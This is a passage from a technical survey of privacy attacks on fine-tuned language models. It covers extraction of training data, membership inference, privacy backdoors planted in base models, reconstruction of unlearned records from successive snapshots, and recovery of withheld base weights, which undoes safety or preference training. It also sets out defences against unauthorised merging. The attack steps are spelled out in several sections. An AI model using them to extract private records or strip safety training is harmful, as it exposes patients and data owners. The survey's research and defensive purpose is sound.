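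Two simple precautions helped. Extreme dropout, which randomly switches off 95% of the adapter's trainable units in each training step, lowered the attacks' best AUC by up to 15 points with little loss of quality. Leaving two of the matrices in each feed-forward block unchanged lowered it to between 62% and 65%, but made the medical model moderately worse. Unlike these precautions, differential privacy comes with a privacy guarantee. It reduced every attack to roughly the level of guessing, but considerably lowered quality and increased computing time.

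### Getting the model to write its training data

Simply asking a fine-tuned model for its training data rarely works. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2025), Li, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on pairs of instructions and responses, then gave it 10,000 of the instructions. It reproduced none of the responses exactly. But when they supplied the true response up to some point and asked only for the next token, the model's first choice was right 83% of the time. The model had learned much of the text, but one early wrong token was enough to make the rest of its output diverge. For example, if the training response to a coding task starts with "def" and the model starts with "Here's", the rest will probably differ too.

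Differentiated Data Extraction (DDE) looks for these slips. The attacker asks the fine-tuned model for a response and picks out at most ten tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.8. At each one, the attacker makes the model use its second most likely token instead and continue from there, producing a set of alternative responses. A base model continues the same openings. DDE then keeps two of the fine-tuned model's responses: the one closest on average to the base model's, in case the fine-tuned model learned the record only weakly, and the one least like its other responses, in case it learned the record very well.

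The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but does need the probability of each generated token and all or part of the instruction (or of the response, if the instruction is the target). Li and colleagues checked 14 commercial services and found that 13 provided such probability information or planned to. Li and colleagues tested DDE on models fine-tuned on 3,000 coding or 3,000 maths examples. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures the overlap in word sequences between two texts from 0 to 1.

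| What the attacker knows | Coding: repeated queries | Coding: DDE | Maths: repeated queries | Maths: DDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction | 0.651 | 0.676 | 0.390 | 0.445 |
| A quarter of its words | 0.569 | 0.614 | 0.227 | 0.296 |

DDE beat repeated querying throughout, but not by much, and it isn't clear how much the base model contributes to the gain. In a smaller maths test, repeated querying gave an overlap of 0.387. DDE gave 0.465 with the true base and 0.463 with Gemma-7B, an unrelated model, so the improvement may come mostly from exploring several alternatives. A high overlap also doesn't prove that the model memorised a record, since any competent model would produce part of the expected answer to a detailed coding task. The results are better evidence that someone can collect useful training material from the model than that a particular record leaks. They cover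 only models in which fine-tuning changed all the weights, so they don't show how much an adapter would leak.

Contrastive Decoding Diffing, which Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, introduced, relies directly on the difference between the two models. At each step, both models assign a probability to every possible next token $w$, and the attacker generates text from the combined score

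$$s(w) = (1+\beta)\log p_{ft}(w) - \beta\log p_{pre}(w)$$

where $\beta$ sets how far to exaggerate the difference. At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. At $\beta = 1$, the default, each token's weight is $p_{ft}^2/p_{pre}$. Suppose that after the word "The", the base model gives "company" a probability of 0.40 and "valve" 0.01, while the fine-tuned model gives them 0.30 and 0.10. Ordinary sampling would produce "company" three times as often as "valve". The combined weights are 0.225 and 1.0, so now "valve" is more than four times as likely as "company". A further rule excludes any token to which the fine-tuned model gives less than a tenth of the probability of its first choice, because the ratio could otherwise favour nonsense.

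The attacker doesn't have to know what the training data is about. Brzozowski and colleagues generated 50 texts from each of 20 fine-tuned models, starting each text from nothing or from a single word such as "The" or "In". They left out the markers that normally frame a conversation, so the model continued a document instead of answering a user. The 20 models came from fine-tuning each of four base models, of 1 to 32 billion parameters, on each of five sets of invented facts about subjects from cake baking to Roman concrete. One language model summarised the texts and another graded the summary from 1 to 5, with a 4 requiring at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the training data. Sixteen of the 20 models averaged 4 or more. The activation-difference method of Minder and colleagues, which needs the weights, averaged 2.42 on the same models.

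Subtraction helped most on the largest model. Without it, the average grade for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 3.49 to 1.82, compared with a fall from 4.31 to 3.71 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. This fits the idea that a large model's general knowledge obscures what it learned in fine-tuning until the attacker subtracts that knowledge.

However, the training documents repeatedly stated the same few invented facts, and such facts are much easier to recover than a ticket that appears once. The most striking recovery, the name Dr. Elena Rodriguez, was also repeated in the training data, because the language model that wrote the documents often gave that name to the experts in them. The name appeared in a quarter to just over half of the documents in four of the five sets, and in 14% to 48% of the texts that the attack generated from the models trained on those sets. In the fifth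 set it appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the generated texts, so an attacker can't assume that a name is as frequent in the training data as in the output.

The attack also did well in a smaller test on existing datasets of causal and temporal reasoning questions, but its grades were mostly for recognising the type of question and its format. It sometimes reproduced the wording of the prompt template and fictional names that appeared in the questions. For a firm that fine-tunes on support tickets, the comparable risk would be exposing a standard reply or the name of a recurring customer or an employee who signs every message. The attack needs both models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Many services provide only the top few, but anyone who downloads a model can compute all of them.

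The same differences in scores can reveal what the fine-tuning data is about without generating any text. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both models on ordinary web pages and list the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often. This gives a list of words, not training records, but it weakens the precaution of mixing web text into the fine-tuning data, described in the previous section. Their method did better than activation differences at every mixing ratio they tried, up to two web texts for each training text.

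### Extraction from contributed expert modules

The tests so far used fairly small fine-tuning sets. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) studied contributions on a much larger scale. Its model is a mixture of experts, which has several versions of its feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each token. Each data owner copies the feed-forward blocks of a public model with 7 billion parameters and trains the copy on its own data while the public model itself stays frozen. The owner then submits the trained copy with a short vector that determines when the router uses it. The aggregator places the copies side by side in one model, without joint training.

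With four experts, the combined model did 41% better on average than the public one. An owner can also withdraw later, because deleting its module removes all the influence of its data from the model, though not from copies that others have already downloaded. But each module is still a set of fine-tuned weights with a public starting point, so anyone who receives it can compute the delta.

Shi and colleagues tested how much training text could be recovered from the weights, using 10,000 documents from their maths data. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document, generated ten continuations of 256 tokens, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original, character by character.

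| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had seen no maths data | 0.1% |
| Model trained on the maths data | 1.6% |
| Combined model, including the maths expert | 0.7% |
| Check: a model trained for 100 passes over a small dataset | 60% |

The 0.1% is presumably text so predictable that a model can complete it without having seen it. The maths data therefore account for about 1.5 percentage points, or 150 of the 10,000 documents. Shi and colleagues expect this to be an upper bound for their datasets, because the maths collection was the smallest and they trained on it for three passes instead of one.

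This rate is not a safe upper bound for other contributors. A hospital with a few thousand reports may make more passes over far less data, which brings it closer to the 60% case. The attack was also basic and did not use the public model as a reference. The lower rate for the combined model gives the owner little protection, because a recipient holds the maths module itself and could probably run it with only the public expert.

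Extraction would be harder for a real attacker than for the researchers. The attacker needs the opening of the document, which is plausible for a report that begins with a standard heading and a patient's name, but not for most free text. Shi and colleagues also checked for success by comparing the output with the original. An attacker without the original would have to decide whether any of the ten fluent continuations was real. Ranking them by how much the loss drops from the base model to the fine-tuned model might help, which would make membership inference a useful second step after extraction.

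Whether 1.5% is acceptable depends on the records. Recovering maths pages from the web matters little, but recovering 150 patients' reports would be a serious breach. For private or sensitive data, Shi and colleagues advise owners to train their modules with differential privacy.

### When the base model or the server is malicious

All of this assumes that the contributor started from a base model that nobody had tampered with. An attacker who supplies the base model can prepare it to store records. A unit in a network has a list of weights and a single offset, called a bias. When one record activates the unit, a step of gradient descent changes the bias by some number and the weights by that number times the record (in the form in which it reaches the unit). Dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias gives the record. This is harmless in normal training because thousands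 of records change the same weights and blur together.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how to prevent the blurring. They altered a pretrained model so that certain units respond to very few inputs and, in most cases, shut down permanently after the first one. The record that activated the unit then stays in the weights through the rest of the fine-tuning. Once the contributor publishes the fine-tuned model, the attacker subtracts the altered base and recovers the records from the delta.

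The attack recovered dozens of training examples from small image and text models, including recognisable greyscale pictures and nearly perfect questions with a few stray words at the end. It required the contributor to fine-tune all the weights for a classification task with plain gradient descent. The tampering also lowered accuracy, and sometimes a unit that failed to shut down ruined the run. Feng and Tramèr report only the runs that stayed useful, reasonably assuming that a victim would notice the others and try again. They left LoRA for future work.

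An attacker who can only query the finished model recovers less text, but can learn with 100% accuracy whether the contributor trained on a chosen record. To do this, the attacker prepares the base model beforehand to react to that record, then sends the finished model a few queries. The attack worked even against models trained with differential privacy when the privacy guarantee was loose.

*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) extended this kind of attack to LoRA in federated learning, where a server sends out a model, many users each train it briefly on their own data, and the server combines the updates they send back. The malicious server supplies both the base model and the adapter's starting values, which it sets so that each column of an adapter matrix picks out the token at one position in the text. The user's update then carries that token back to the server almost unmixed. The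 adapter's rank limits how many tokens one layer can reveal, but the server uses several layers, so a low rank gives less protection than it might seem to.

With texts of 16 tokens and an adapter of rank 4, reconstructions from three of the four language models tested were nearly perfect. Those from the fourth scored 0.73 to 0.82 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text. The server recovered about 98% to nearly 100% of the tokens when a single update covered eight texts, and 42% to 52% when it covered 64. Reconstructions were also less accurate for longer texts. In a test on image models, the recovered pictures closely resembled the originals.

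MineGrad needs more access than a privacy backdoor. The server must receive an individual user's update from a single training step, whereas many contributors to a merge train for thousands of steps and send only the final weights. The altered model is also useless for its supposed purpose, because Sami and colleagues did not try to preserve its accuracy. They argue that federated training usually runs unwatched in the background and that the attack needs only one round, so the server may already have the data by the time anyone notices. Their argument is plausible for a phone that trains overnight, but less so for a hospital whose staff check the model before using it.

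A contributor can avoid both attacks by taking the base model from a publisher it trusts and checking that its copy matches the published one. Members of a consortium should therefore not simply accept whatever base model the aggregator sends them.

### The dispute over membership inference

A contributor may not need to worry about membership inference if the base model has not been tampered with. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that it is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that defending against it often reduces accuracy without any benefit. The paper examines 13 influential attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. It counts an attack as effective only if the target model is not overfitted and is good enough to deploy, and the attack is right almost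 every time it flags a record and takes a reasonable amount of computation. No attack met all four conditions. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge, 27 involved models that were over 10 percentage points more accurate on their training data than on new data.

Their point about reliability is the most important one here. Suppose a share $p$ of the records that an attacker tests were really in the training set. If the attack flags a share TPR of those records and a share FPR of the others, then the fraction of flagged records that are true members is

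$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

If an attack flags 20% of members and 2% of non-members, and half the tested records are members, 91% of the flagged records are members. This falls to 53% if one tested record in ten is a member, and to 9% if one in a hundred is. Jebreel and colleagues require 95% precision when one record in ten is a member, so an attack must flag members at 171 times the rate of non-members. Only 16 of the 61 combinations met this requirement.

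The review covers only predictive models and leaves language models to future work, but the arithmetic of precision applies to any model. LoRA-Leak's results don't show whether its attacks would pass, because they are AUC values on test sets in which half the records were members. The test sets are also small for this purpose. With 512 outsiders, one false alarm gives a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and the attack would then have to catch a third of all members to reach 95% precision. The starting probability can change, however. Someone who knows that a patient had a scan at the hospital in the right year might reasonably start from 50%, and the attack would then need to catch members at only 19 times its false-alarm rate.

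The objection about computation largely doesn't apply to fine-tuned models. Eight of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation, mostly because the attacker had to train several extra models to learn how a model behaves on records it wasn't trained on. With a fine-tuned model, the attacker can use the public base model instead and only has to run each record through two models. The condition about deployment doesn't protect contributors much either. The review compares each target with the best published result on the same benchmark, but a model for one firm's tickets has no such benchmark, and the firm presumably shares the model because it works.

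A small dataset makes overfitting more likely, but LoRA-Leak suggests that an attack can partly succeed without much of it. Llama-2's average loss was 0.950 on new medical questions and only 0.021 lower on those in the training data, yet the attack reached an AUC of 77.5%. So a contributor can't conclude from a small average gap that every record is safe. It remains an open question whether an attacker could identify even a few members with near certainty in such a model.

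Jebreel and colleagues also raise a more basic objection about what an attacker would learn. If the training data cover only part of a population, someone else might share the details that the attacker knows, so the person can plausibly deny that the record is theirs. If the data cover everyone, membership is already known. This argument is strong for tables with a few columns, such as age, postcode and income, but weaker for a page of free text, which is usually unique. Jebreel and colleagues also accept that membership is sensitive in itself when everyone in the dataset has a condition such as HIV. Narrow fine-tuning sets often have a shared sensitive trait of this kind.

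To test whether a record was in the training data, an attacker needs its text, and someone who has a patient's report already knows most of what the hospital wants to keep confidential. The test reveals something new about the patient only if the people in the dataset share a trait that the text doesn't mention. For example, finding that a routine blood result was used to train a model for HIV patients suggests that the patient has HIV. For most contributors, extraction therefore seems the greater risk, because it can produce text that the attacker never had.

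A contributor with a dataset like the HIV example can measure its own exposure better than an outsider can, because it knows which records it used and can hold back several thousand similar ones before training. It can run the LoRA-Leak attacks on its model and count how many training records they flag at a threshold that flags almost none of the held-out ones. A high count is a good reason not to release the weights, but a low count is less conclusive because it covers only the attacks that the contributor tried.

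## Comparing several released versions of a model

A contributor can test a model carefully before release and still expose its records later by releasing another version. Deletion is the clearest case. Suppose a patient asks the hospital to delete her report, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation often entitles her to do. The hospital removes the report from its files, alters the model so that it forgets the report, and publishes the result. Anyone who kept the earlier snapshot can now subtract one from the other:

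$$\theta_{old}-\theta_{new} = (\theta_{old}-\theta_{pre})-(\theta_{new}-\theta_{pre}) = \tau_{old}-\tau_{new}$$

Subtracting one version from the other cancels the base weights, so the attacker doesn't need them. It also cancels much of what both versions learned from the remaining records. The deleted reports may therefore account for most of the difference, whereas any one report is a small part of a single delta, which combines the effects of thousands.

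How much cancels depends on how the hospital makes the model forget. In exact unlearning, the hospital retrains from the base model without the deleted records. This removes their influence completely but takes about as much computation as the original training. Approximate unlearning alters the existing weights instead. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which updates the weights to raise the model's loss on the deleted records. *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) refines negation by building a low-rank delta for an unwanted class or behaviour and subtracting a multiple of it. The snapshots then differ by exactly that multiple.

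*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed deleted images from the difference between a model's weights before and after unlearning. The attack treated this difference as an estimate of the deleted image's gradient, then adjusted an artificial image until its gradient pointed the same way. After approximate unlearning of one image, the object in the reconstruction was usually recognisable. The attack worked much less well after full retraining, except with tiny training sets. When 128 images were deleted at once, only a few reconstructions were recognisable. An attacker who could only query the models could often still tell which class of image the owner had deleted.

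### Reconstructing deleted text

Text is harder to reconstruct this way, because an attacker can't turn one word into another by small adjustments as with the brightness of a pixel. *TRACE* (2026) presents a search that gets around this problem. The attacker needs the weights of both snapshots but no part of the deleted text. The search has five steps:

1. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Gradient ascent changes the embeddings of tokens that occur in the deleted text and usually leaves the others alone. The attacker therefore lists all tokens whose embeddings differ between the snapshots.
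2. From this list, the attacker picks tokens that could start a sentence, such as capitalised words and opening quotation marks.
3. The attacker extends each of these openings by every token on the list and scores the results.
4. The attacker keeps the best-scoring sequences and extends them again. This continues until they fall into roughly as many distinct groups as the attacker hopes to recover records.
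5. A narrower search then completes these openings into full texts, skipping any that a finished text already covers.

The score compares the perplexity $P$ of a sequence under the two models:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{P_{new}(x)-P_{old}(x)}{P_{old}(x)^{A}}$$

The numerator is large if unlearning made the text harder to predict. The denominator penalises text that the old model already found unlikely. The exponent $A$ grows with the length of the sequence, because even a memorised sentence is hard to predict from its first few words. An invented example with $A=3$ shows why the score needs both parts:

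| Candidate | Perplexity, old model | Perplexity, new model | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted sentence about a rare heart defect | 3 | 20 | 17 | 0.63 |
| Standard sentence, still in the training data | 3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.011 |
| Jumbled words | 500 | 900 | 400 | 0.000003 |

An attacker who used only the old model's perplexity couldn't tell the deleted sentence from the standard one, and one who used only the gap would choose the jumbled words.

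The researchers tested the search on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and on MUSE, a set of BBC news sentences. They deleted eight records at a time. On TOFU, with LLaMA2-7B and gradient ascent, the search recovered 95.00% of the deleted records exactly. The same search guided only by the old model's perplexity recovered 28.75%. Across six models, six unlearning methods and both datasets, exact recovery ranged from 61.25% to 96.25%. The larger models generally leaked more.

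"Exactly" means that every word of the record appears in the right order in one of the reconstructions, which may also contain other words. The score doesn't count false reconstructions. In a published example with 32 deleted news sentences, the output included a passage on a political party's finances with sums of money that appear in none of the deleted sentences. An attacker without the originals might well mistake those figures for real ones.

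The old models had also memorised their data fairly well, after five passes over it. With four passes, exact recovery of the news sentences from TinyLlama, the smallest model, fell from 76.25% to 51.25%. A contributor who trains for fewer passes would probably leak less, as with the attacks on a single release. The number of unlearning passes made little difference.

The researchers also varied the conditions of the attack:

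| Change in conditions | Test | Exact recovery before | Exact recovery after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 deleted records instead of 8 | LLaMA2-7B, TOFU, gradient ascent | 95.00% | 71.09% |
| Output probabilities instead of weights | TinyLlama, MUSE, NPO | 76.25% | 55.00% |
| New snapshot compressed to 4 bits per weight | LLaMA2-7B, MUSE, NPO | 95.00% | 95.00% |
| Full retraining instead of NPO | MUSE, four training passes | 51.25% | 5.00% |

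Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a more stable alternative to gradient ascent. The result for large deletions may understate the risk, because an attacker with more computation can widen the search. With 32 deleted news sentences, tripling the search width raised exact recovery from 86.56% to 92.81%. Nobody has tested deletions of thousands of records.

LoRA usually leaves the embeddings unchanged, so a contributor who unlearns by training an adapter would block the attacker's first step, which is getting a list of tokens. The researchers didn't test this case directly. The closest evidence is the test with output probabilities, where the attacker had to consider the whole vocabulary at every step and still recovered 55.00% of the records. Freezing the embeddings would therefore make the search slower and less accurate but probably wouldn't stop it, at least for a small model that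 had memorised its data. A larger vocabulary should make the search harder.

Some models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, so unlearning changes nearly every embedding. For one such model, Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers took the 6,000 tokens whose embeddings had changed most and still recovered 65% to 71.25% of the TOFU records exactly.

### When the owner retrains from scratch

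The attacker in the test behind the last row's 5.00% knew nothing about the deleted text, so full retraining may be less safe than that figure makes it look. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who knows how each record begins. Someone looking for a particular patient's report may well know her name and date of birth.

The attacker gives this opening to both models and exaggerates whatever the old one predicts more strongly than the retrained one. The formula is the same as in Contrastive Decoding Diffing, with the retrained model in place of the base. The retrained model is a better reference for this purpose because it has already learned the hospital's general vocabulary and report format, and lacks only the deleted records. Wu and colleagues chose settings that correspond to $\beta=1.0$ for Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) and $\beta=0.4$ for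 Llama2-7B. They ignored tokens to which the old model assigned extremely low probabilities.

They fine-tuned each model for two or three passes, then fine-tuned again from the pretrained weights with a tenth of the data removed. For the public datasets, the attacker knew the first half of a sentence or the question that went with an answer. The table gives the share of deleted records that the attacker completed exactly.

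| Data | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Simulated patient records | Not stated | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

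Retraining a model without the deleted records protects them from anyone who has only the new version. But someone who kept the old version could already extract 14.0% of the patient records before the deletion, and publishing the retrained model raised this by half, to 21.0%. Most of the exposure in the medical test therefore came from the original release, which the hospital can't take back. On two of the three public datasets, publishing the second version at least doubled what an attacker could extract from Phi-1.5.

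Wu and colleagues tried two ways to obscure the comparison. They added unrelated text during retraining, up to ten times as much as they had deleted, but this reduced extraction only slightly. Adding random noise to each training step could reduce extraction to roughly the level possible with the old version alone, but with that much noise the model was barely better than it had been before fine-tuning.

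### Hiding the difference, or withholding a snapshot

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearnShield*, designed a defence for approximate unlearning that costs much less accuracy. The image attack depends on the direction of the difference between snapshots, so before release the owner adds a small change $\delta$ to the new weights that turns this direction away from the original one. Writing $\Delta$ for the original difference, the owner chooses $\delta$ to make the following sum small:

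$$1+\cos(\Delta,\Delta+\delta)+\lambda_1\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert f_{new}(x)-f_{new+\delta}(x)\rVert$$

The cosine term changes the direction of the difference, and the next term keeps the change $\delta$ small so that the model stays accurate. The last term compares the model's outputs on the deleted image $x$ with and without $\delta$, so that adding $\delta$ doesn't undo the deletion.

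On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the defence lowered the structural similarity between reconstructed and deleted images from 0.753 to 0.288, where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.2%. Random noise lowered the similarity to 0.474 and reduced the model's accuracy to the level of guessing. When the attacker knew about the defence and tried to match the altered difference, the similarity was still only 0.307.

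The tests covered only image models, and mostly the deletion of a single image. The defence seems unlikely to protect text as well, because the search in *TRACE* doesn't use the direction of the difference. If $\delta$ changed every embedding slightly, it would make the list of candidate tokens less precise. But the last term of the sum is meant to preserve the new model's outputs on the deleted data, and the perplexity gap comes from those outputs, so an attacker could ignore the embeddings and search the whole vocabulary.

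A simpler protection is to make sure that nobody outside has both snapshots. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* that attackers rarely have both, because the owner normally replaces the old model as soon as the new one is ready. This is plausible for a hosted service, although users may have saved its earlier answers and probabilities, and engineers often keep old versions in case an update fails. It doesn't apply to a public hub, where the owner can't remove copies that others have downloaded, or to a consortium whose members receive every new version. If one member's deletion is the only change between two rounds, all the other members can compute the difference. A new merge issued after one member leaves creates a similar pair.

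Zheng and colleagues also show that when an image classifier has been made to forget a whole class, an attacker can often work out which class it was from the new version alone. If a firm deletes everything about one product, the identity of that product could be the fact it most wanted to hide.

Contributors therefore have good reason to batch deletions and combine them with other training before publishing. Both measures make the difference between versions harder to interpret, though neither guarantees protection. If a model is already on a public hub, withdrawing it without publishing a replacement may be the safest option for the deleted records. This leaves the old exposure unchanged but doesn't add a second snapshot for comparison. However, people still using the old version would have no corrected one to move to.

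### Several models from one dataset

Models trained on the same data can reveal more together than separately, even if they aren't successive versions. For example, a hospital might use the same scans to train one model to find fractures and another to estimate age. An attacker can get some evidence from each model about whether a particular scan was in the training data, then combine it.

Suppose an attacker starts with a 10% probability that a scan was in the training set, and each model's answers double the odds. One model raises the probability to 18%. If the models' errors are independent, six models multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to 88%. An attack that looks harmless on each model alone could therefore be a serious threat to the dataset.

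Real models trained on the same records tend to memorise some of the same things, so the gain is smaller. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this gain for attackers who could only query the models. In one test, the AUC for membership inference rose from 65.6% with three models to 78.2% with six. Models with very different tasks added the most. In an experiment on celebrity photographs, the attacker started with a model that classified people by sex. Adding a model that assessed noses raised the AUC by 16 points, while adding one that detected hats raised it by less than 2.

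A contributor that tests each model separately would miss leakage that appears only when the models are compared. It should run membership inference on all the models it has released from a dataset together, including old ones, and repeat the test before releasing another.

### Recovering a withheld base model

Comparing siblings can also reveal the base model they share. In most cases so far the base is public, but some developers keep it private or are not allowed to redistribute it. In 2023, Meta's licence for its first LLaMA models did not allow users to redistribute the weights. Vicuna's developers, among others, therefore published only their chatbot's delta, which users added to a copy of LLaMA they had obtained separately. A delta-only release complies with such a licence because the delta is of little use without the base. However, it does not hide the contributor's own training,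 because an attacker gets the delta without having to subtract the base.

Another developer might do the opposite and publish complete fine-tuned models while withholding the base, perhaps because the base lacks safety training. Each published matrix is then a sum of two unknown parts:

$$W_i = W_0 + M_i$$

Each released model's weight matrix is a sum $W_0 + M_i$, where $W_0$ is the base matrix and $M_i$ is the change made by one fine-tune. Separating the two terms requires more than one model, and becomes possible with several if each change has low rank, as it does with LoRA.

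Suppose that each fine-tune changes just one row of a matrix, which is a rank-one change. Model 1 changes the first row, model 2 the second and model 3 the third. Someone with only models 1 and 2 sees that they differ in the first two rows but can't tell which model has the original version of either. With model 3, they can see that models 2 and 3 have the same first row, so that version must come from the base. The same comparison recovers the other rows. Real low-rank changes affect many rows at once but only in a few directions, and different fine-tunes usually use different directions. In principle, three models are enough to recover the base if the directions don't overlap and the weights are exact.

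Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, turned this idea into a practical attack, which works on each layer separately:

1. Average the matrices of all the fine-tuned models as a first guess at the base.
2. Subtract the guess from each model, and keep only the strongest patterns in the singular value decomposition of what remains. This is the estimate of that model's low-rank change.
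3. Subtract each estimated change from its model and average the results to get a better guess at the base.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the guess settles.

The attack needs no training data and doesn't run the models. It first limits each change to rank 1 and gradually raises the limit, which makes it faster and more accurate. The attacker doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks either. Subtracting one model from another cancels the base and leaves a difference whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. With enough pairs, the attacker can work out each adapter's rank, and the estimates were right in all the hundreds of combinations Horwitz and colleagues tried.

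They tested the attack on models whose base is public, so they could check the recovered weights against the true ones. The error below is the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference between the two, averaged over layers, so a drop of 1 means the squared difference is ten times smaller.

| Base model | Fine-tunes used | Error of one fine-tuned model | Error of the recovered base |
|---|---|---|---|
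| Vision Transformer, an image classifier | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, also trained on human preferences | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

The recovered models also behaved like the originals. Recovered Stable Diffusion produced almost the same pictures as the true base, and recovered Mistral gave answers very similar to those from before its preference training, so the attack had undone that training. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public website, where strangers had uploaded them for their own purposes. Recovering Mistral takes less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

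Mistral may have needed more fine-tunes because the researchers trained all of them on random 80% samples of the same data. The fine-tunes' changes probably overlapped, which makes a vote among them less informative. Higher ranks also make recovery harder. With five fine-tunes of the Vision Transformer, the attack worked well at ranks of 8 and 12 but largely failed at 32 in one test. The attack doesn't apply to models in which fine-tuning changed all the weights freely. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence for the models it does apply to.

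The attack estimates every $M_i$ along with $W_0$, so whoever recovers the base also gets each fine-tuned model's low-rank change and can examine it like any published adapter. A firm that gives several customers their own LoRA-tuned versions of a private model therefore can't rely on the secrecy of the base to protect what each version learned from its customer's data, because those customers can pool their copies, recover the base and subtract it from each copy.

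## Unauthorised merging and the weight transformations meant to block it

A free-rider who adds a published model's delta to their own model needs neither the owner's data nor any further training. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) reports that, on one workstation, merging small image models by task arithmetic took 1.59 seconds, while fine-tuning the base took 2.57 hours, not counting collecting and labelling the data. The free-rider also gets most of the skill. A model that read house numbers with 97.46% accuracy on its own still reached 84.13% after a merge with models for six other tasks. A version of Llama 2 that recognised emotions in text scored 99.8% on its own and 97.6% after a merge with a general assistant.

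Fingerprints can help an owner prove afterwards that a merge contains their model. The defences in this section are meant to make the merge fail, while the published model still works normally when used unmerged.

### Different weights with the same outputs

Most of these defences exploit the fact that many different sets of weights compute the same function, which is also why models without a common base merge badly. A feed-forward block in a transformer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where $\sigma$ acts on each hidden unit separately. The owner can pick a permutation matrix $P$, which reorders the units, and publish

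$$W_1' = PW_1,\qquad b_1' = Pb_1,\qquad W_2' = W_2P^{\top}$$

Permuting a model's units leaves its outputs the same, but a free-rider who adds the permuted weights to another model's combines unrelated units. If every contributor applied the same permutation, their models would still merge, so permutations can also be useful inside an aggregation protocol.

Attention layers, which let a model relate one token to another, offer more freedom. Each attention head compares tokens through the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, $W_QW_K^{\top}$. For any diagonal matrix $A$ without zeros on its diagonal,

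$$(W_QA)(W_KA^{-1})^{\top} = W_QW_K^{\top}$$

so the owner can enlarge the query weights and shrink the key weights to match. The value and output matrices form a second pair that the owner can rescale in the same way. The example below reduces a head to one query weight and one key weight. The owner multiplies the first by 10 and divides the second by 10, and the free-rider merges with $\lambda = 0.5$.

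| | Query weight | Key weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.9 | 3.1 | 5.89 |
| Owner's fine-tuned model | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.00 |
| Owner's protected model | 20.0 | 0.3 | 6.00 |
| Free-rider's model | 2.1 | 3.3 | 6.93 |
| Merge without protection | 2.05 | 3.15 | 6.46 |
| Merge with protection | 11.05 | 1.8 | 19.89 |

Without protection, the merged product lies between the two models' products, but with protection it is about three times too large. In a real network, this kind of error occurs in every head of every layer.

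Any invertible matrix $A$ works, diagonal or not, if the owner multiplies $W_K$ by the transpose of $A^{-1}$, because no activation function comes between the two multiplications. Llama and Qwen models, however, rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on each token's position, so only matrices that commute with those rotations cancel exactly.

### Four defences compared

| Defence | Change to attention | Change to feed-forward blocks | Outputs of the published model |
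|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | Rescales the paired matrices in each head | Permutes the hidden units | Unchanged |
| MergeLock | Multiplies the paired matrices in each head by random invertible matrices | None | Unchanged |
| MergeBarrier | Multiplies the query and key matrices by an orthogonal matrix | Replaces the weights with coefficients of a polynomial | Nearly unchanged |
| MergeGuard | Trains the weights differently, then resets some of them to the base | The same | Somewhat less accurate |

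PaRaMS, a method by Wei and colleagues, chooses the permutation that moves the feed-forward weights as far as possible from the base and draws the scaling factors at random. In one test, merging a car-recognition model with an aerial-scene classifier gave 70.29% accuracy on cars and 94.24% on scenes. Protecting the car model before merging reduced these figures to 0.51% and 2.13%, so the merged model also lost the free-rider's existing ability to classify scenes.

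PaRaMS was less effective for LoRA adapters. The merged Llama 2 model kept 52.7% accuracy on emotions, compared with 21.4% when fine-tuning had changed all the weights. For adapters, Wei and colleagues apply only scaling, with no permutation, apparently between the adapter's two factors. If so, a free-rider could remove the protection completely by multiplying the factors together, because the scaling cancels and the product is the delta.

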